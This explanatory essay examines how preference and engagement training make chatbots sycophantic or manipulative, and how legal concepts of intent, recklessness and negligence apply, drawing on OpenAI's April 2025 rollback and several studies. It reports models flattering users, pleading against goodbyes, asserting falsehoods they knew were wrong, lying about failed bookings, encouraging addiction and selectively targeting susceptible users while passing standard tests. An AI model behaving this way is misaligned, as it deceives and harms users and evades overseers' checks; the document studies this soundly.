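# Intent and effect in legal definitions of AI manipulation

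## How a chatbot can come to manipulate without a designer, and what the law means by intent

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so companies adjust it further, and much of that adjustment relies on people's reactions to its answers. The adjusted model can develop habits that nobody specified, which researchers call emergent behaviour. Two kinds matter most for the law of manipulation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts or their interests support. Retention behaviour is anything a chatbot says or does that keeps a user in a conversation or brings the user back, such as a plea to stay when the user types "good night".

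*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts human flattery, which is deliberate and serves the flatterer, with sycophancy in AI systems, which it traces to training data, training objectives and design choices. This difference matters legally because some rules on manipulation depend on what someone intended, and others on how a practice affects people. Sycophancy that nobody intended could therefore fall under the second kind of rule but not the first.

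### From ratings to a habit

Preference training adjusts a model to produce answers people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three steps. First, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, many thousands of times. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score. Third, the company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No step contains an instruction to flatter, but the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the raters favoured, including preferences they could not have named.

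Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the last step affects a bias in the ratings. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to one. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

In an invented example, a chatbot puts unearned praise into 20 of every 100 answers before training, so the odds of praise start at 20 to 80. Raters comparing a praising answer with a plain one of equal quality are nearly indifferent, picking the praising one 55 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for reward models, turns that preference into a score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of praise by 55/45, or about 1.22.

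| Training pressure (β) | Answers with unearned praise |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference stays the same throughout, but the training compounds it. If the raters had instead picked the plain answer 55 times in 100, a pressure of 20 would have cut praise to under one answer in 200 by the same arithmetic. A chatbot that never praised at the outset would not start, because multiplying zero leaves zero. Training of this kind works on behaviour the model already produces occasionally, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing will occasionally produce flattery and pleading.

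Real training differs from the formula because reward models learn from limited data and companies stop well short of the mathematical optimum. So Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write more and more candidate replies and kept the one with the top score. This made agreement with the error more common on the prompts where endorsing it had scored higher, and less common on the rest. Preference training therefore amplifies the reward model's existing bias, whether towards sycophancy or towards correction.

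Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor an answer that agrees with a misconception because agreement can feel kinder or because they share the misconception. They also conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply. Users rate replies to their own prompts when an app asks them for a thumbs-up.

### How engagement enters

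Usage data accumulate automatically, whereas a rating requires the user to press something. An engagement signal is a measure of use, such as session length or next-day return, that a company adopts as a training target or uses to choose which version of a chatbot to release.

Chai Research, a company that runs a platform for social chatbots, used such a signal as a reward early on. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on user logs, counting a reply as good if the user went on chatting after it, so nobody at Chai had to describe what a captivating reply looked like. Their system then drafted four replies at a time and sent the one with the highest score. The best variant also marked a reply down if the user asked for a new one. In live tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, it raised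 the share of users still active after thirty days by about 30 percent relative to the same chatbot without the reward model.

A chatbot can also become manipulative through release decisions. A company gives two versions to separate groups of users, counts who comes back, and releases the version that more people return to. They may return for a reason that nobody at the company has looked into. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a signal that Meta can use both to train a chatbot and to decide which version to release. They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would tap a heart on a message. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores tracked the real rate of hearts so closely (a correlation of 0.95)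 that the researchers recommend using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that would please users less. When they used the model as a training reward at its highest weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28 percent in a live test.

It also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, which nobody had asked for. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to earn a heart, because users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. This habit pushed users to leave the conversation, the opposite of retention behaviour. Han and colleagues mention next-day return as another signal a company could use, and rewarding a chatbot for return would not encourage the same habit.

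The nearest real parallel to a companion app trained on whether users return comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot named Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 39 measures of what a user will do after a given reply, including agreeing with the chatbot, thanking it, leaving, and returning on a later day. The researchers first tested rewards on simulated users. Rewarding predicted return alone achieved only about half the retention gain of a blend of 26 signals, because whether a user returns tomorrow is weak evidence of which of today's replies is better. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95 percent of the blend's gain, which the researchers identify as the familiar sycophancy effect, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages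 and disclosed less.

Zhu and colleagues caution that their simulation can rank rewards but cannot measure the size of an effect, so the 95 percent figure deserves little weight. They also declined to release the single-signal versions, on safety grounds. Slingshot instead released a version trained on the blend, which includes signs of therapeutic progress. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, it raised next-day return by 2.15 percentage points. The case shows that a company can train for return and still check for sycophancy before release. It also suggests that if a company does not check, flattery may turn out to be the easiest way to raise return.

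### The scale of fault

Lawyers grade fault by what was in a person's mind, or should have been. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, sets out four grades. Liability without any fault ranks below all four.

Intent is the highest level on the scale. A person acts with intent, or "purposely" in the Code's wording, when causing the result is their conscious object. A man who sticks out his foot to make a rival fall intends the fall.

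Knowledge requires only awareness that the result is practically certain. In a well-known case excerpted in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*, a boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down. He could be liable without wishing her any harm, provided he knew that she was substantially certain to hit the ground. American tort law, which governs compensation for private wrongs, counts this knowledge as intent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of that law reproduced in CALI's casebook chapter *Intent*, defines intent as either purpose or knowledge that the consequence is substantially certain. The *Model Penal Code* treats purpose and knowledge as separate states of mind. The word "intent" in a statute may therefore include or exclude knowledge, depending on which tradition the drafters followed. The Code also makes it harder to escape liability by avoiding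 the facts, because it treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless that person actually believes it doesn't exist.

Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who sees a red light and speeds through anyway, hoping the crossing is empty, is reckless. But the threshold varies. A California jury instruction for elder-abuse cases, in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2003), requires that the defendant knew harm was highly probable, which is a higher bar than substantial risk. Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have failed for two hundred years to settle what the term means.

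Negligence does not require awareness. *Introduction to Tort Law*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a surgical team that leaves a clamp inside a patient. Nobody wanted or noticed this, but a careful team would have counted the instruments. Under the *Restatement*, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, courts are to weigh the foreseeable likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The *Model Penal Code* sets a higher threshold for criminal negligence, a gross deviation from reasonable care.

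Strict liability does not depend on fault. In the textbook's example, a manufacturer takes every possible precaution, including inspections, but still sells a defective product that injures someone, and in many states it must pay for the injury.

A state of mind also needs an object, and people often confuse one object with another. In *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana case in the CALI chapter, a worker sprayed gas from a cutting torch towards a colleague's groin as a prank, and the gas ignited and burned him. The jury found no intentional wrong because the prankster had not meant to burn anybody. The appeal court reversed the verdict because he had meant the gas to touch the man, or knew that it would, which was enough for battery. A company that trains a chatbot may likewise intend some results and not others. It surely intends to run the training, and it probably intends that more users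 return. Whether it intends the pleading that brings them back, and whether it intends any harm the pleading does, are separate questions.

### Three things that "intent" can refer to

Writers on AI manipulation use the word "intent" for three things: the wish for some advantage, the purpose of a compliment, and the plan behind it. All three belong to the same person when a human flatters someone, but they are separate in the case of a trained chatbot.

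One possible meaning of intent is the company's aim, or what the people who make its decisions wanted. The *Model Penal Code*'s scale of fault was designed for this kind of intent. The code applies to natural persons and, where relevant, to corporations, and a chatbot is neither. Evidence of a company's aim comes from its emails, meeting minutes, targets and bonuses.

Intent can also mean the purpose of a technique. A countdown clock on a shopping page serves to hurry the buyer, even if the shopkeeper copied the page from a template and never thought about the clock. A chatbot's plea when a user says goodbye serves to keep the user there, as anyone can see from its words and timing. The plea may also have survived training because it kept users, which is a further reason to speak of its purpose. An observer can establish all this without knowing what anyone at the company had in mind.

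The last is the goal that the trained system appears to pursue. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentives from intent. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour raises its reward during training, but it may never act on that incentive, for instance because it saw too little data. The paper reserves "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. On that usage, a chatbot that pleads only because pleading text has become likely after the word "goodbye" has no intent. A chatbot that switched to guilt when pleading stopped working, and to flattery when guilt stopped working, would be a much better candidate. Telling the two apart is hard because nobody can yet read a language model's picture of the world directly from its internals. The paper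 makes no claim about minds or moral status, and it adds that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

The ambiguity affects arguments in practice. "Nobody intended this" may be true of the company's aim even when the purpose of the plea is obvious. "The AI wanted to keep her talking" may fairly describe a pattern in the system's behaviour without proving anything about what its makers knew.

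### The example app

An invented companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, makes it easier to compare legal rules. Its maker sells it to the public in the European Union and the United States. The maker trains it on users' ratings of its replies and on whether users return the next day, and also uses next-day return to choose which version to release. The written instructions describe a warm and supportive character and don't mention praise or goodbyes.

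The app learns to overpraise and to plead. It tells a user who plans to quit a job and live off an untested business that the plan is brilliant. When a user says that it is time for bed, it replies that it will be lonely and asks for a few more minutes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of similar behaviour, in which companions describe themselves as hurt by, or afraid of, being abandoned. The paper lists optimising for engagement among the possible causes, along with training data that already contains such talk and the wish to make a character believable, but it presents these links as hypotheses.

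Research on training supports the overpraise more firmly than the pleading. In the Slingshot simulations, next-day return was a weak guide to individual replies, so there is reason to doubt that it could teach an app to plead. The release test avoids that weakness because it compares whole versions over thousands of users. Suppose one version happens to plead more than another, and 42% of its users return the next day, compared with 40% for the other. The maker releases the version that pleads more, and the next round of training starts from that version.

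The app behaves identically, and affects its users identically, at three stages. Only what the maker knows, or ought to know, changes.

- At stage one, nobody has noticed. The staff see ratings and return going up and take this as a sign that people like the product. No one has read the transcripts with goodbyes in mind.
- At stage two, published research has made the behaviour foreseeable. Papers describe how training on approval breeds flattery and how companion apps hold on to departing users. The maker has run no test of its own, and its engineers may or may not have read the papers.
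- At stage three, an internal test has shown the behaviour. The app pleads at 300 of 1,000 goodbyes, and a version without the pleas brings back 40 users in 100 instead of 42. The managers read the result and keep the pleas. They wish nobody harm, and they would gladly drop the pleas if the number held.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke worries about the managers' choice at stage three. In *The case for regulating AI companions*, he starts from the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because the model flattered its users. Goedecke accepts that models are "grown, not designed" and that companies struggle to control them. But he doubts that "mistake" is still the right word once the emergent behaviour makes money, since a company that optimises for revenue and engagement will drift towards such behaviour whether or not any one employee would choose it. He argues from incentives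 and offers no measurements. His argument still shows that stage three differs from the earlier two because the maker could remove a habit that began as an accident of training and has decided to keep it.

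## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and what flattery does to people

The best-documented case of a commercial chatbot learning to flatter is an update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI published two explanations, and journalists later interviewed employees about what they had noticed before the launch. The accounts largely agree on the sequence of events but differ on how clearly staff had recognised the flattery, which matters a good deal for determining fault.

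### OpenAI's account

At the time, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model gave replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", which OpenAI attributed to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model drew on users' earlier conversations and on fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward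 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A check of this kind can fail without being removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the primary signal carries 90 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal 10 percent, the honest reply scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the weights are 60 and 40 percent, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training favors flattery.

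OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that adds the changes one at a time. The explanation is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues found that training amplifies any bias in the reward, but the evidence for it is OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI also says that its offline tests before the launch, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said it "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style.

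Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The managers therefore had to weigh favorable metrics against the testers' unease, and they relied on the metrics. OpenAI has since described this as "the wrong call".

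The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended.

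### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It adds a motive that OpenAI's own explanations barely mention. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, and a handful reached the A/B test. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

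In its explanation, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" without saying which ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A company spokesperson told them that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI therefore appears to have used the return rate as an engagement signal for choosing between versions. Nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI also used it as a training reward.

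Employees also described a stronger warning than the company did. A team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, unless the company meant only formal testing.

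OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back only as far as a version from late March, known to staff as GG, which it told the public had "more balanced behavior". But GG was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

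### Aimed at, known, foreseeable or missed

OpenAI deliberately sought answers that users would rate highly and a version of ChatGPT that they would prefer. If the reporting is right, it also wanted more users to come back. Neither the company nor its employees suggest that anyone wanted flattery, and the Model Spec is evidence against such an aim.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew. The people who decided on the launch certainly knew that some testers were uneasy, because they weighed that unease against the numbers. If the reporting is right, a team inside the company had also correctly identified the problem. This amounts to awareness that the model flattered users. If harm is the result in question, legal knowledge would require more than that, namely awareness that the flattery was practically certain to harm someone. Recklessness fits the launch better, since the managers consciously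 set a warning aside. It is debatable whether the risk they disregarded was substantial, because the testers had complained about how the model spoke and, as far as either account shows, had not warned of danger.

The flattery was foreseeable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them. Failing to test for a known risk when a test is available makes a fairly ordinary case for negligence.

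The investigation quotes Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about the general danger of training chatbots to keep people coming back, which had worried staff since 2020, when a companion app called Replika ran on OpenAI's technology. Her remark is evidence that the company had thought about emotional dependence, but not that anyone foresaw what HH would do.

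OpenAI underestimated the size of the change. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, though about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Compared with the example app, the launch of HH falls between stages two and three, because people had noticed the behaviour but nobody had measured it. Keeping GG comes closer to stage three. By then the chief executive had publicly called the recent versions too sycophantic, and the company kept one of them because removing it would have meant losing something it valued. But that was ability at mathematics and coding, whereas the example app's maker would lose returning users, and OpenAI had also said that it was working on fixes.

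It is therefore fair to say that nobody designed the flattery, but people at OpenAI made decisions that helped produce it. They chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, chose how much those ratings should count, and released HH despite the testers' doubts. Developers can also use rewards to discourage flattery. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the published report on that model's testing, documents a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy.

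Research from November 2026 complicates the part of this account that attributes the flattery to users' ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models learned to imitate example answers selected by their developers. By the end of that stage, they already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers had a much larger effect on one of the three tests, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. Scores on that test rose from 41–53 percent to 74–84 percent.

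Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. They studied small models trained on fixed, published datasets, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's explanation of what happened when it gave more weight to a live stream of user ratings. But a company cannot simply say that its users taught the model to flatter if most of the flattery came from examples the company picked.

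### Whether flattery changes what people do

A rule based on effects needs evidence about how AI affects its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large body of such evidence. *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, with 11 models and 2,405 participants.

The researchers first measured how often the models took the user's side. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that the park has no bins because visitors should take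 their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Human advisers endorsed the person's conduct in 39 percent of the advice cases in which they took a clear side. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On the Reddit posts, the models said the user was not at fault 51 percent of the time, ranging from 18 percent for Google's Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen, a Chinese model. They endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts. Press reports combine the advice and Reddit results and say the models endorsed users "49% more often" than humans did, but the gap must be in percentage points, because the study included only Reddit posts in which humans had found the user at fault. The study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these figures do not describe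 the version that OpenAI withdrew.

In the experiments, some participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person at fault, then read an AI's reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. Another 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table shows the difference the flattering version made and whether each result concerns an opinion or a decision.

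| Measure | Difference with flattery | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of having been right | 43–62% higher in written conflicts, 25% higher in real ones | Opinion |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10–28% lower | Stated intention |
| Letters to the other party that apologised or admitted fault | 50% of letters, compared with 75% | Closest to a decision |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9–15% higher | Opinion |
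| Trust in the AI's competence and morals | 6–9% higher | Opinion |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | Stated intention |

The percentages for certainty and willingness to make amends are changes in average scores on a seven-point scale. For people discussing their own conflicts, certainty rose by about one point and willingness fell by about half a point. These are moderate shifts, though a single conversation produced them.

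The letters are the only record of something participants did, but they are a weak substitute for a real apology. In the 2025 version of the paper, only participants with invented conflicts wrote to the other party, and nobody checked whether those with real conflicts later apologised to anyone. The study therefore gives good evidence that flattery changes opinions and intentions, and suggestive evidence that it changes decisions. Satisfying a rule that requires a changed decision would take stronger evidence, such as a follow-up a month later.

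A second difficulty is that the study compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable, so part of the measured difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The Decoder lists the lack of a truly neutral condition among the study's limitations. A case against the example app would face the same problem. The fair comparison is the same app without the overpraise, and using an app that scolds its users would exaggerate the difference.

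Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants also judged the flattering and unflattering versions equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's reply used the word "unconventional" for this and attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that people know chatbots flatter them but do not realise that this makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

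O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, quotes Cinoo Lee, a co-author, as saying that a more neutral delivery made no difference to the effect of flattery as long as the content stayed the same. According to The Decoder, telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not protect them either. A law that only requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines would therefore probably not reduce this effect.

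The results also help explain why OpenAI's A/B test did not reveal the problem. If people rate flattery as better advice and expect to return for more, a test that counts ratings and return visits will record flattery as an improvement. Cheng and colleagues likewise conclude that developers have little reason to curb a behaviour that keeps people using the product.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

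OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default in August 2025. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises an earlier audit in which graders scored overt praise in long ChatGPT conversations. On a scale where 3 was the most intense, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

Some users disliked the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to those who wanted it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users revolted when OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring the model, although only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

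Klem and Peters also tested four models from 2026 for sycophancy. Researchers usually test a model through the access that companies sell to software developers, because it is easy to automate. The public uses an app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory. Klem and Peters sent the same Reddit conflicts through both and collected 57,000 replies. They counted four things as sycophantic: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of the dispute, and clearing both parties of blame when each told their side of the same quarrel.

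| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates are not comparable with the 51 percent in the *Science* study, because they count gentle criticism, which may be tactful. Telling both sides of a quarrel that they are not at fault is a clearer sign of sycophancy, since the verdicts contradict each other. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through developer access, while DeepSeek did it less often in the app (43 percent) than through developer access (82 percent). Klem and Peters could not determine which features of the apps caused the differences. Tests for a legal case should use the product that consumers use, because tests through developer access can overstate or understate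 its sycophancy.

Chatbots become more sycophantic in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of which already have successors. When the user held a false factual belief, the chatbot asserted the falsehood itself within five turns in 25 to 51 percent of conversations. Within 25 turns, the rate ranged from 65 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97 percent for Gemini. The models endorsed stereotypes less often, in 20 to 62 percent of the full-length conversations.

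Few real users would argue a point for 25 turns, so these figures measure how much pressure a model can take and are weak evidence of how often it gives way in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging or moralising ones. But in this experiment, Sonnet 5 still gave way on 74 percent of the false beliefs. It also judged the replies, which may have biased its own score, though a human checker agreed with its verdicts in 88 of 100 sampled turns.

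Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, so Tang and colleagues could check it for the correct answer. In 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed where a model gave in to the user, the reasoning still contained that answer. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, when the sensors detect metal. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and outlined a correction, but its reply on the twelfth turn agreed with the user and left the correction out.

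Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model chooses to please the user. It is better evidence of a goal in the system than a flattering reply alone, and it rules out simple ignorance in those cases. But it does not establish intent as Carroll and colleagues describe it, which involves planning around an objective. After twelve turns of pressure, a concession may be the most likely next text whatever the reasoning contains, and a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether that happened or the model planned to win approval.

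## Experiments in which training produced manipulation that nobody asked for

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. In an experiment, researchers can change only the training and compare the same model before and after. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, with simulated users whose approval was the only reward. The model learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage addictions. In one setting, it learned to behave this way mainly with the users who would reward it.

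### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. They designed four kinds of conversation and had another model generate about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
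| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking, gambling or stealing | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking help | Not hearing about errors (the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this) | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky step | The whole chat, if the user takes the step and enjoys it | To omit the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
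| Political questions | Agreement with the opinion behind the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits apps where users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model and more simulated users.

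Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

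The settings are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and the researchers concede that the feedback in the risky-step setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does once some users reward harmful replies, but not how often real users do. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues, who used fixed public datasets, found that preference training added so little sycophancy.

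### How the model singled out susceptible users

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged their gambling, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Harmful replies could win over the "gameable" users, while the rest gave higher ratings to sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, similar to the notes kept by a chatbot's memory feature. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

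The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to give other users ordinary, sensible advice. This happened even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, and the researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were lower.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can produce targeted manipulation even when few users are gameable. Suppose a gameable user rates harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a model that always gives sound advice averages 7.92. One that always encourages averages 2.14, so training will eliminate indiscriminate encouragement. But a model that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02, the highest of the three. If the model can tell the groups apart from the profile, training pushes it towards targeting.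 The gain over always giving sound advice is a tenth of a point, which a company watching average ratings could easily overlook.

### What the standard tests missed and which remedies failed

The researchers ran the trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test adds a line such as "I think the answer is…" to a quiz question and measures how much accuracy changes. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem or argument they claim to have written. The toxicity test gives the model unfinished sentences to complete. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users showed no difference. This would be expected if the harmful behaviour depends on cues that the test questions do not contain.

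Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour, first by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a company using this remedy could see better results while the behaviour continued.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether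 they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions counted hidden errors as deception, yet it let many of these replies through. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model harmful.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. Such a penalty requires a way to recognise the unwanted behaviour. Agreement with a stated error is fairly easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell when a remark about the weather is manipulative.

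A model acting as judge could detect overt harm, provided it was given conversations like those used in training. Outsiders rarely have those conversations, so the company that trained a chatbot is much better placed than a regulator or a user to find out what the training did.

### Warmth as an innocent aim

Manipulation in the Williams experiment came from rewarding approval, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used no such reward in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

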